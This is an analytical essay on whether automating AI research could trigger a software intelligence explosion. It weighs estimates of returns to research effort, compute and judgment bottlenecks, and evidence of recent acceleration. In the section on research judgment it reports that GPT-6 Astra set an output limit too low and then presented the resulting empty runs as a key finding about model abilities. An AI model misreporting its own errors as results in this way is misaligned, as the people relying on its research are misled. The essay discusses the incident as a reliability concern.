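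To measure research effort, Ho and Whitfill counted papers on computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models in OpenAlex, a catalogue of academic publications. They had only an average growth rate for efficiency in each field, not yearly figures. They therefore used a Bayesian method from *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024), which starts from loose assumptions about the parameters and narrows them as far as the data allow. Computer chess has better data, since ratings track each improvement in a chess program, but chess programs aren't the software that would build the next AI.

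The central estimates of r range from 1.2 to 1.9. The highest is for language models, with a 90% interval of 1.07 to 3.21. The intervals for the other two fields are 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, so r could easily be below 1 in either. The three fields are also not independent evidence, because they share ideas and researchers, and all three estimates depend on paper counts.

The number of papers is a weak measure of research effort because ideas cross between fields. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, commonly uses residual connections, which owe much to work in computer vision. Counting only language papers would miss that work, but counting all AI papers would include a great deal that never helped language models.

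Ho and Whitfill therefore tried a second method, using OpenAI's inputs from 2022 to 2025. The company's computing budget grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold. They gave computing power two-thirds of the weight, roughly its share of research spending, and assumed that software efficiency tripled each year. These figures give an r of about 0.96. This method leaves out academic research, which OpenAI uses and which has probably grown more slowly. Including it would lower the measured growth in effort and raise r, perhaps back above 1.

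Both methods cover years when computing power was growing fast. On Ho and Whitfill's simplest assumption about compute bottlenecks, holding computing power fixed would cut r by two-thirds, to below 1 in every case. However, *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) reports conflicting results from two models of the same bottleneck.

### Forethought's estimate

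Eth and Davidson argue in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that r could well be high enough for progress to accelerate after full automation. Davidson and Houlden then ask how large the acceleration would be in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). They start from Epoch AI's estimate of r for computer vision, which they consider the best data available, and adjust it step by step for what it leaves out.

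| Adjustment | Reason | r afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting estimate | Computer vision, training efficiency only | 1.4 |
| × 2 | Efficient training also gives more capable models, not just more copies | 2.8 |
| × 1.45 | Developers also improve models after pretraining | 4 |
| × 0.75 | Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| × 9/16 | Researchers no longer get new scales of hardware to exploit | 1.7 |
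| − 0.5 | Returns worsen before full automation arrives | 1.2 |

The final 1.2 is close to the original 1.4 only because large corrections happen to cancel. The factor of 2, for example, is a compromise between about 1.7 from small machine-learning experiments and about 2.5 from studies of human productivity. With 1.7, the same adjustments give a final value of about 1. Davidson and Houlden allow for this with a range from 0.4 to 3.6, which gives roughly a 60% chance that progress accelerates at first. Their r already includes a deduction for fixed computing power, unlike Ho and Whitfill's 1.2 to 1.9, so the two ranges do not measure quite the same thing.

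Davidson and Houlden's scenario begins when AI can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. Estimates of how much AI of about this ability would speed up software progress, which included a survey of just five researchers, ranged from 5-fold to 28-fold. Davidson and Houlden chose a median of 8-fold, with a range from 2-fold to 32-fold, partly because earlier AI systems would already have made the easy improvements.

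After running many simulations with different parameters, they estimate about a 60% chance that the software loop would compress more than three years of overall AI progress into one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. They describe the model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation and trust its results to no more than one significant figure.

This forecast is fast but not very hyperbolic. With every parameter at its median, applying its rule step by step gives about 26 software doublings in the first year, compared with four a year recently. The forecast assumes that software accounts for half of AI progress, so this amounts to a little over three years of progress. But each doubling at first takes only 3% less time than the one before, and r drops below 1 after seven or eight doublings. The pace peaks about a sixth above its level right after the eightfold jump,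 so almost all of the compression comes from the jump. If r starts at 0.9 instead of 1.2, the first year still brings a little over two years of progress.

Whether r is above 1 therefore matters less for the first year than the debate over it suggests, but much more for later years and for whether close to ten years of progress could happen in one.

### How far software can improve

The value of r can't stay above 1 forever, because software can't improve without limit. Davidson and Houlden subtract a fixed amount from r each time software doubles, chosen so that r reaches zero when software reaches its limit. They then have to estimate how far away that limit is.

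Davidson and Houlden use human learning as a reference point. The brain performs perhaps 10^15 operations a second, or 10^24 over thirty years of learning. If the first AI able to automate AI research needs 10^28 operations to train, it learns about 10,000 times less efficiently than a person. Human learning could be more efficient too. The brain has around 10^14 connections but takes in only about 10^9 moments of experience, far fewer than would suit a language model of that size, and people spend much of their time on things unrelated to their work. Adding up guesses like these, Davidson and Houlden estimate that the limit on learning efficiency is 6 to 16 orders of magnitude above the first fully automated system. The largest gain they found on record was two orders of magnitude in three years.

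These guesses matter a great deal to Chan and colleagues' result, which holds only if r stays constant. If r fell as Davidson and Houlden assume and the limit were 11 orders of magnitude away, the pace in that calculation would peak at about five times its starting level. It would reach ten times the starting level only if the limit were at the far end of the range.

The range may be too narrow. In the LessWrong discussion of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson told critics it was fair to say the true uncertainty is much bigger, and that a wider range would put more probability on really dramatic explosions. A wider range should also include limits less than six orders of magnitude away, which would make the loop fade sooner.

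### Using the model outside its range

Even with perfect data on the past, the model might not predict a software explosion well. Economists tested it on whole economies, where the number of researchers and their productivity grow by a few percent a year. In a software explosion, research effort would grow by orders of magnitude within a few years. The equation has no limit on how much work researchers can do in parallel, so it probably overstates what a sudden increase in their number would achieve.

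Past growth in computing power is another source of error in estimates of r. Some software improvements, such as the transformer, give big gains only with a lot of computing power. If an estimate attributes these gains to research effort alone, r will look higher than it would be with a fixed stock of chips.

The model also measures research effort by the number of researchers, while people worried about an intelligence explosion mostly have smarter AI in mind. Ho and Whitfill note that infinite copies of GPT-2, a weak language model from 2019, would arguably change little. One brilliant researcher may likewise contribute more than any number of mediocre ones. If so, gains in ability would add more to research effort than the model accounts for, and the true r would be higher. But intelligence has plausibly grown more slowly than efficiency, so measuring A by intelligence would lower r.

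With errors this large in both directions, the existing estimates don't show whether r is above 1, but they do make it hard to be confident that it is below. Ho and Whitfill think that more statistical analysis of historical data would add little and that experiments would now be more useful, such as one that gives research teams randomly chosen computing budgets and compares what they discover. Only AI companies have figures on how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI researchers, and Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring the companies to report them.

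## What could slow the loop inside an AI laboratory

The estimates of r allow for ideas getting harder to find, but a loop with r above 1 could still stall if something other than research labor ran short. Chan and colleagues discuss possible shortages of computing power for experiments, time for training runs, data, and people to do the tasks that AI can't. They think AI could overcome all of these, but call the evidence preliminary and mixed.

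### Computing power for experiments

Researchers find most software improvements by trying ideas out, and every trial needs chips. If the stock of chips is fixed, each AI researcher can run fewer experiments as the number of researchers grows. How much this matters depends on whether more thinking can make up for fewer experiments.

Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ, to measure how easily one input can replace another. If σ is above 1, labor and computing power are substitutes, and enough of one can make up for a shortage of the other. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and the scarce one limits output. Suppose the two matter equally at the start, and research labor then grows a hundredfold while computing power stays fixed. Research output rises about 30-fold if σ is 2 and tenfold if σ is 1. If σ is 0.5, output not quite doubles, and even infinitely many researchers could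 only double it.

Chan and colleagues argue that extra labor could matter a lot, because AI progress would probably slow dramatically with a tenth as many researchers. That is plausible, but it doesn't show that ten times more researchers would speed progress up dramatically. With σ at 0.5, cutting the staff to a tenth would reduce research output by 82%, while a tenfold increase would raise it by only 82%.

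Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ using data from 2014 to 2024 on how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek changed their mix of chips and staff as the cost of each changed. When they measured chips by raw computing power, chips and staff looked like substitutes. But the largest training runs also grew fast over this period, and a useful experiment may have to be a fixed fraction of the size of the largest run. If so, a company with 100 times the computing power and a largest run 100 times the size can run only as many experiments as before. When Whitfill and Wu allowed for this, chips and staff came out as complements.

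Whether a fixed stock of chips slows the loop therefore depends largely on how much researchers can learn from small experiments. If small experiments are enough, a laboratory can run a great many of them on the chips it has. But if researchers can learn only from experiments near the size of the largest runs, the number of useful experiments stays about the same even as the number of researchers grows enormously. According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data suggest that a software explosion is impossible in that case, but it is unclear whether experiments have to grow along with the largest runs. Developers can already extrapolate from very small runs to larger ones, and AI researchers might get better at it. However, small runs may reveal little about what works at ever larger scales.

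Past software progress gives some support to the pessimists. Hans Gundlach and colleagues retrained older model designs with and without particular innovations, then extrapolated the results to the largest scale. As Tadepalli reports in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), they could account for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Changes whose benefit depends on scale contributed a factor of 2,700, and everything else contributed a factor of only about 2.6. Researchers running small experiments could easily undervalue an improvement that helps mainly in large models.

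Forecasters differ widely on how strong this brake is. Davidson and Houlden cut r by a quarter, which would lower Ho and Whitfill's central estimates to between 0.9 and 1.4. Ho and Whitfill's simplest assumption cuts r by two-thirds, which would lower the same estimates to between 0.4 and 0.6.

### The length of training runs

A large training run can take three months or more, and for most of that time it uses the methods its developers had when it began. This is a minor problem at today's pace of progress. But if software efficiency doubled every two weeks, methods would improve about 90-fold during a three-month run, and the model would be far out of date by the time it was finished.

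Developers would probably respond with shorter training runs. The effective compute in a run is roughly its length multiplied by the efficiency of the software at its start. A company that wants the best model by a given date should therefore start the run about 1.44 doubling times beforehand, which is three weeks if software efficiency doubles every two weeks. That run would use less than a quarter of the chip time of a three-month run but have about seven times the effective compute.

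Chan and colleagues mention two other ways around the problem. A developer can keep improving one model after pretraining instead of starting again, and more efficient training lets a model reach a given level of capability sooner. But a company that halves the compute a model needs must choose between training the same model in half the time and training a better one in the same time.

No direct evidence shows how far such workarounds can go. Training runs can't be made arbitrarily short, because some steps have to happen in order and developers need time to check whether a run has worked. As Ord's argument about generation times implies, a minimum run length would limit the loop's eventual speed. It would do much less to prevent the loop from speeding up.

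### Data

Expert demonstrations can partly make up for the shortage of internet text, but Chan and colleagues note that people may struggle to produce useful ones for superhuman systems. Models that learn from automatically checked attempts, as they already do in mathematics and coding, depend less on both internet text and expert demonstrations.

Much of AI research suits this method. An agent can change training code, run it, and measure whether the model learns faster. In biology, testing an idea may require a laboratory experiment that takes weeks and gives noisy results. A shortage of data could therefore slow AI's progress in medicine without slowing the loop much.

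Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* fits this account. It finds a speed-up on three measures, which are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily check an answer. It adds that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks without such checks.

Some parts of AI research can't be checked quickly either. Newsroom America gives the example of choosing a new research direction, where success is hard to define and slow to confirm. If models learn mainly from checkable work, they may stay weak at these parts, and people would have to keep doing them.

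### Tasks AI cannot yet do

Suppose AI instantly does nine-tenths of the work in research and people must do the rest. If every project needs all the tasks in fixed proportions, the same staff can finish at most ten times as many projects. The tasks that don't speed up come to account for most of the total cost, which economists call a Baumol effect. But the limit rises as AI takes over more tasks, so the speed of automation matters as well as the share automated at any one time. Chan and colleagues cite theoretical work by Davidson and others in which sufficiently fast automation of both software and hardware research can trigger an explosion despite such bottlenecks.

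Tadepalli, an economist at the research institute GovAI, calculates what rate of progress is fast enough for software alone. The standard growth model combines all research labor into one quantity, which Tadepalli replaces with two, capability and efficiency. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much it gets done on those tasks per unit of computing power. Efficiency also includes doing a task better, not just with less computing power.

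The table applies Tadepalli's formula with the paper's baseline elasticity of substitution between tasks, 0.61. It shows research output as a multiple of what the human staff could produce alone.

| AI labor, relative to the human staff | Half of tasks automated | 90% of tasks automated |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 2 | 2 |
| 100 times | 5.5 | 68 |
| 10,000 times | 5.9 | 315 |

Improving only the efficiency or only the capability of AI has limited effect. With half the tasks automated, increasing AI labor from 100 to 10,000 times that of the human staff adds only 8%, because people can't keep up on the other half. If AI supplies only as much labor as the human staff, going from 50% to 90% automation adds nothing, because the company spreads the same AI labor over more tasks.

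In the long run the slower of the two governs progress, so a software explosion needs both of these conditions:

Efficiency: λη > β

Capability: λμ > (1 − σ)β

The terms λ and β have the same meaning as in the standard growth model. When software quality rises by 1%, efficiency rises by η% and the share of tasks only humans can do shrinks by μ%. Since software quality has no natural unit, Tadepalli restates the conditions in terms of growth rates that researchers can estimate:

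Efficiency returns = growth of efficiency / growth of research labor

Capability returns = rate at which the human-only share shrinks / ((1 − σ) × growth of research labor)

Both have to be above 1. Efficiency returns are essentially r, applied to the cost of running AI instead of training it.

### How close the two conditions are

Tadepalli estimates that efficiency has been growing about 2.5-fold a year and research staff about 2.4-fold. This gives efficiency returns of 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. The central estimate is barely above the threshold of 1, but the true value could be well below or well above it.

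Capability is harder to estimate because nobody has a full list of research tasks. Tadepalli infers it from METR's time horizon, assuming that AI can do every task shorter than the horizon and none longer. Based on the spread of task lengths in METR's suite, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work left to people. Software accounts for 46% of the horizon's growth, and more computing power accounts for the rest. These figures give capability returns of 3.45, with an interval from 0.60 to 8.22.

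Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from their plausible ranges. Both conditions held in 49% of them. Efficiency alone fell short in 37%, capability alone in 7%, and both in the remaining 7%. Tadepalli says that 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because it depends on ranges chosen to cover weak and partly outdated evidence.

The figure of 3.45 makes capability look safer than the simulations' median of 2.01 does. Two of the baseline inputs, the elasticity of substitution and the measure of spread in task lengths, are well above the middle of Tadepalli's ranges.

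Most of the uncertainty is about efficiency. None of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency growth produced an explosion, while 85% of the fifth with the fastest growth did. The published estimates differ by more than a factor of ten. Tadepalli's preferred source, which tracks the falling price of running models at a fixed score on a science test, would give efficiency returns of 1.36 if used alone. Gundlach and colleagues' estimate of the part of efficiency growth that doesn't depend on scale would give about 0.1.

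Anthropic's figures on its own use of AI allow a rough check on the capability estimate. The company has sorted its model research into 378 kinds of task and rated how far AI does each, but it has published only totals. According to Chan and colleagues, the company says that AI completed 1% of its research and development work with only high-level human supervision in March 2026, and 26% in August. The share left to people fell from 99% to 74% in five months. With that rate, and the same 46% credited to software, Tadepalli's formula gives capability returns of about 1 instead of 3.45. The data cover only five months at one company and measure what staff handed over, not what AI could have done, so this result should not replace the main estimate, but it does make the capability condition look less secure.

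The model leaves out experiments and training runs. Its only chips are those that run AI researchers, so the 49% applies to a loop without one of the most important constraints on its speed, which makes an explosion look more likely than it should. The model also treats research judgment better than any human's only as an efficiency gain on the tasks concerned, which makes an explosion look less likely. Nobody has a good estimate of either effect. And because people always keep some tasks in the model, it can't describe full automation, which is where Forethought's analysis begins.

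### The evidence on research judgment

Tadepalli's estimate assumes that AI will take over research tasks from shortest to longest. Some short tasks may take much longer to automate than their length implies, and the tests published in late 2026 suggest that the main example is tasks that require judgment.

In METR's November tests, models failed to design evaluations that METR's staff found useful and were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised by the results.

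In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded six models on work done by Epoch AI's staff, such as planning research projects and designing graphics. A score of 100% meant that Epoch could hand the task over to the model. The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%, and their work on every task would have needed revision or been rejected. The models could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into workable experiments.

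In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the tested models' output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A person can fix the limit in a minute, but only after noticing that the finding is wrong. An automated laboratory that makes such mistakes would build later experiments on false results, and running more copies of the model might not help if they all make the same mistake.

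Models are getting better at this work. Hong and colleagues dropped one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually does it acceptably on the first attempt. But in Hong's test of newer models, even Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two with the highest ECI scores, fell short of the standard.

Models do much better when success is measured by a number. In METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of their own working time to make a training script run faster. METR randomly assigned them to use Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up from the newer model alone.

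Chan and colleagues, however, cite studies in which AI was, in some situations, better than experts at predicting which research ideas would work and which next steps were worth taking. Choosing between ideas is a narrower skill than deciding what to study, and it is easier to train because researchers can check the predictions against results. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel accepts that current models are less productive because they lack basic learning abilities, but he still expects superintelligence by 2030.

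In Tadepalli's model, the loop can't sustain itself if AI's judgment never improves and people have to keep doing a tenth of research tasks. Research output could still rise more than 300-fold before reaching a limit, though that limit is only tenfold if tasks can't substitute for each other at all. A lasting weakness in judgment would therefore be a good reason to doubt a runaway explosion, but a weaker reason to doubt a large one-time jump.

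### Naam's skeptical case

Ramez Naam, a futurist and novelist who is usually optimistic about technology, brings many of these doubts together in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026). He expects very rapid AI progress but no sudden explosion soon. His central claim is that, on the best current data, the self-improvement loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself.

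Naam first argues that AI is already superhuman at some narrow tasks and that real research is harder than benchmarks. The evidence on judgment supports both points. In a later essay, Naam finds that extrapolations from METR's tests overstate the horizon on real work at 80% success by a factor of 33 at OpenAI and 41 at Google for the same models. However, Tadepalli's capability condition depends on how fast the horizon grows, not on its level. At the baseline values, the condition would fail only if the horizon on real work took more than about 15 months to double. At the simulations' median, the threshold is about 9 months. Naam argues that the gap between the tests and real work is widening, but would have to show that it is widening enough to slow the doubling that much.

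Naam also argues that AI's contribution brings sharply diminishing returns, even when the statistics about it are impressive. We should expect this if tasks are complements. Chan and colleagues report that AI wrote over 80% of Anthropic's approved code by May 2026. If people still had to write the other fifth and tasks came in fixed proportions, coding could go at most five times as fast, and coding is only part of research.

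Three more of Naam's points concern diminishing returns: progress takes exponentially more resources, ideas get harder to find, and better AI may be necessary just to maintain the pace. All three are probably true, but they don't show that the loop will fade. In the growth model, AI supplies the extra research labor, and if better AI only maintains the pace, r is 1. The points would count against an explosion only with evidence that r is below 1, and existing estimates fall on both sides of 1.

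The claim that progress shows no sign of acceleration has held up worst. Epoch AI finds acceleration on three measures, though mostly in domains where results can be checked. METR's assessment of Anthropic came out after Naam's essay. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimated that the company was progressing at roughly twice its earlier rate, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times, and observed no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

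Naam's factor of 5 to 10 is harder to judge, because a loop is weak while people still do most of the work. If AI supplies a fifth of research effort, doubling its contribution raises the total by only 20%, so the loop is about a fifth as strong as it would be if AI supplied everything. A loop that is five times too weak today could then be just strong enough at full automation. If Naam means the factor to hold even after full automation, it implies returns of only 0.1 to 0.2. That is below Tadepalli's whole 95% interval for the slower of the two returns (0.44 to 2.21), although the scale-independent estimate from Gundlach and colleagues would support it.

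Naam relies mainly on OpenAI's figures to show that the loop is weak, but Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI. Outsiders can't check this. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Naam calls this irresponsible for a company that expects AI to double its pace of progress soon, and wants other companies to publish the kind of data that OpenAI does.

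## Whether AI progress has sped up

On most measures that go back far enough, AI progress was faster in 2026 than in 2023. METR's time horizon and the ECI both show the pace rising by 40% to 100% in 2024 and then holding fairly steady. OpenAI's pretraining loss shows a sharper speed-up that began only in early 2026. AI's help with research could explain a faster pace, but so could a single large improvement, or faster growth in computing power and staff. Each explanation leads to a different forecast.

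### Time horizons and the ECI

METR put the time horizon's doubling time at seven months in March 2025, and Kinniment and colleagues put it at 3.6 months in November 2026. But the speed-up happened before 2026, perhaps well before. *METR Time Horizons* reported the faster rate in early 2026, and Kwa and colleagues had found a similar one for the 2024 models alone. That estimate used six data points, too few to rely on at the time, but later measurements agree with it. The horizon has doubled about five times since early 2025. If feedback had made each of those doublings 10% shorter than the last, the doubling time would now be about two months rather than 3.6.

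Part of the change could come from the test itself, since METR has added longer tasks and removed flawed ones. But Epoch AI used a single version of METR's results for the whole period and still found a speed-up. The human times matter less, because counting failed human attempts would raise the horizons by 28–47% in ErnestScribbler's reanalysis but hardly affect their growth.

The ECI shows a similar pattern. According to Epoch AI, the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. At five points per doubling of the time horizon, this is equivalent to the doubling time falling from 7.5 months to four. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) explains that the method behind the ECI assumes nothing about how capability changes over time or with computing power, so it builds in neither a constant rate of progress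 nor a change in rate.

The date and size of the break depend on how the analysts divide the data. When Epoch AI separated the models by type, it found that scores rose 6 points a year for non-reasoning models and 14 points a year at the frontier since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models. For the time horizon, Epoch AI found a speed-up of only 40%, starting in October 2024, which would shorten a seven-month doubling time to five months. Individual scores are also imprecise. The 90% interval for o1-mini, one of the first reasoning models, runs from 133 to 138, equal to four months of progress at the new rate. The estimate of the earlier, slower rate depends partly on scores from before 2023, which are even less certain.

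A break in the frontier also need not mean that the whole industry sped up, because the frontier is just the best score from any company so far. nostalgebraist (2024) separates the ECI by company in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread with comments up to late 2026, and finds that the 2024 break came from OpenAI. Its models' scores began to rise faster, overtook the other companies' scores and then set the frontier for a while. Anthropic's scores show no speed-up in 2024 but a similar one in late 2025.

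### How to test for a break

A line with a bend in it always fits past data at least as well as a straight line, because it has more parameters to adjust, so a better fit alone does not show that a trend has changed. Statisticians have two main ways to check whether it has. One is to apply a penalty for each extra parameter and accept the bend only if it improves the fit by more than the penalty. The other is to fit both lines to the early data and see which predicts the later data better, since a line that bends to follow noise will usually predict badly.

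Epoch AI's test, from April 2026, compares how well eight curves predict later scores. The curves include a straight line, a line with a break, an exponential and a hyperbola. For the ECI, the analysts fitted each curve to the data up to June 2024 and measured how far its predictions were from the scores of the next six months. Then they added one more AI model to the data and repeated the process until the data ran out. They did the same for the logarithm of the time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems.

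Across the first three measures, the best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. But for each measure on its own, several curves that keep steepening did about as well, so the test supports a speed-up but doesn't establish its shape. The analysts also checked that the result did not come from companies releasing models more often, which can make progress look faster than it is.

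WeirdML showed no speed-up. It allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Developers have focused their recent training on the programming and mathematics that dominate the other three measures, not on conditions like WeirdML's. That would explain the difference, but WeirdML has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a real speed-up could easily go undetected.

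A test for a break in the trend is weaker if the analyst chooses the break's date after seeing the data. Suppose an analyst has 13 models and wants at least three on each side of the break, which leaves eight places to put it. If each place had an independent 5% chance of showing a false break, at least one would do so about a third of the time. The chances are not independent, so the real figure is lower, but it is well above 5%. The models are not fully independent either, since several may share one base model.

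The choice of models and curve also matters. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redrew METR's chart of Anthropic's AECI scores in several ways and found that a jump followed by a moderately steeper line also fits well. A jump and a change in slope can look alike for a year or so, but a forecast for 2030 depends heavily on which one happened.

### The loss curves

OpenAI's loss data is in log-perplexity, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token (a word or piece of a word) that actually came next, averaged over the text (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists Pachocki's figures as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4 and about 0.76 for a recent model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics. The probability given to the typical correct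 token therefore rose from about 37% to 40% to 47%.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two connected straight lines to the 13 models, leaving out one internal model. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. At the faster rate, loss falls by about 0.12 in nine months, compared with 0.08 for the whole step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.

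A change of that size is unlikely to be noise, even with so few models. The figure of seven is less certain, because the slow line averages over two very different periods. The step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 took a year at most and lowered loss by about as much as the whole line falls up to 2026. The rest of the line, from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, is flat except for the unusually large GPT-4.5, so the figure of seven compares 2026 with a period when OpenAI's base models mostly did not improve. From GPT-4 to the model at 0.76, loss fell by about 0.04 a year on average, and the 2026 rate is about four times that.

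Mowshowitz mentions a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for the new tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) it introduced with GPT-4o. The new tokenizer tends to produce fewer, longer tokens, which are harder to predict. If it used 5% fewer tokens for the same code, the loss per token would rise by about 0.05 with no change in the model's ability, enough to hide two years of progress at the slow rate. Correcting for that would lower the ratio from seven to roughly four. The 2026 drop would remain, since the tokenizer changed two years earlier.

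Ord suspects that the shape of the whole curve comes from how it was measured. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits it tested the models on only a small amount of text. All of that text is code from OpenAI's own codebase. If AI wrote part of it, newer models might predict it better because they trained on similar code, though no one has shown that this happened.

On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer published the company's loss curve next to OpenAI's in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which discusses loss as a basis for limits on AI development. Loss falls over time in both curves. The levels are hard to compare because different tokenizers and training data give different scores. Falling loss alone doesn't show that progress has sped up, since OpenAI's loss was already falling slowly before 2026. The timing of changes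 is the most informative comparison. If Anthropic's curve bent sharply in the same months as OpenAI's, that would count against any explanation that applies only to OpenAI.

Loss and the ECI did not speed up at the same time. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o with OpenAI's reasoning model o3. Their losses are roughly equal, but their ECI scores are 127 and 149, a gap equal to nearly a year and a half of progress at the recent pace. The 2024 speed-up therefore came mostly from training after pretraining, while the 2026 speed-up is in pretraining.

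The time horizon kept doubling at about the same rate while loss fell in 2026. Gains from reinforcement learning may have been fading, as *METR Time Horizons* predicted, with better pretraining making up the difference. Alternatively, the benefits of better base models may not have shown up in the tests yet, or the tests may be too noisy to show them.

### What each cause predicts

A one-time gain leaves models permanently better than they would have been on the old trend, but progress then returns to its earlier rate. The shift of computing power into reinforcement learning may be a gain of this kind. Such a gain can be gradual, and one that takes two years looks like a steeper trend until it ends.

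If the cause is faster-growing inputs, the steeper slope lasts as long as the inputs keep growing at the faster rate. These inputs could be spending on chips, hiring, or the computing power models use on each task. One can check for the last of these by comparing how quickly the time horizon and the cost of running a model on METR's tasks double. If the cost doubles faster, companies are paying more and more for each hour of work, which they can't do indefinitely. Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* argues that most of the recent progress probably didn't come from such spending.

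Of the three causes, only a strong feedback loop would keep making the trend steeper even if staff and chips grew no faster than before. A weaker loop, with returns to research effort below 1, could look much like a one-time gain. Even a strong loop would steepen the trend too slowly to notice while AI does only a small part of the research.

The table applies this to OpenAI's loss, taking 0.76 as the level in November 2026. For the one-time gain, it uses the slow rate from before 2026 and the average rate since GPT-4. The last column shows when loss would reach 0.70, because Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of roughly 0.68 to 0.70.

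| Cause of the 2026 fall | Later fall per year | Loss in November 2027 | Reaches 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-time gain | 0.02 to 0.04 | 0.72 to 0.74 | Between mid-2028 and mid-2029 |
| Faster-growing inputs, still growing at the new rate | 0.156 | 0.60 | April 2027 |
| Strong feedback loop | More than 0.156, and rising | Below 0.60 | Before April 2027 |

By mid-2027, loss in the first two rows would differ by about 0.06, nearly as much as between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so a few more models should be enough to tell them apart. Telling the second and third rows apart will take longer and also require data on inputs. Raschka would like to see loss plotted against training compute instead of dates. The new models would lie below the old curve if the software had improved, and on it if OpenAI had only used more compute.

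Even that comparison would credit software with some gains that come from more compute. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with made-up numbers. A company trains a model on 10^25 operations in 2025 and a better one on 3 × 10^25 in 2026. Matching the new model with the 2025 methods would have taken 10^26 operations, so the new methods look 3.3 times as efficient. But some methods work better at larger scale. If the company trained the 2026 design on only 10^25 operations, the resulting model might match what the 2025 methods achieve with 2.5 × 10^25, a 2.5-fold gain. The smaller figure applies to a loop that has to run on a fixed stock of chips. Davidson guesses that the difference is small in practice, because companies probably measure efficiency every few months and compute does not grow much in between.

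### A backlog at OpenAI

The explanation that most easily fits OpenAI's loss data is that the company released several years of pretraining advances within a few months. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years before a model code-named Spud arrived around March 2026, close to the bend in METR's chart. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at once. GPT-6.2 Astra followed within five or six months by gw's estimate, long enough for another large training run. On this account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied two years of ordinary human research, and then scaled up with computing power it already had. gw does not claim this is definitely true, but calls it the null hypothesis and criticizes METR for leaving it out.

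The losses of individual models support this. GPT-5.5, from early in the decline, had about the same loss as GPT-4.5, released in February 2025. The first part of the 2026 improvement thus only brought OpenAI back to a level it had already reached with a much larger model.

Scaling laws, the formulas researchers use to predict loss from compute, point the same way. In their usual form:

L = E + a × C^(−α)

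Here L is the loss, C is effective compute, E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, and a and α are constants. The annual fall in loss is then α × (L − E) times the annual increase in ln C. Because L − E shrinks as models improve, the loss can fall seven times as fast only if ln C grows more than seven times as fast. If effective compute in pretraining had been growing tenfold a year, it would have had to grow more than ten-million-fold in 2026, which is not credible. If it had been growing only 1.5-fold a year, growth of about 17-fold would be enough, and a company that is catching up could plausibly manage that. The main alternative is a new method that changes the constants, which would be a breakthrough rather than progress through a backlog.

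A backlog alone would produce one large drop in loss followed by slow improvement, but loss kept falling through GPT-6.2 and is lower still in the internal model. gw attributes this to OpenAI's spare computing power, so the backlog account combines a one-time gain with a temporary rise in inputs. AI may also have helped, since OpenAI's researchers were using AI agents throughout. But the data so far can be explained without a feedback loop, and the backlog account can be tested, because it predicts that loss will fall more slowly once OpenAI has used up its spare capacity. Pachocki, by contrast, thinks an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining, like the recent one in mathematics, is conceivable as soon as 2027.

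### Whether "faster" means anything

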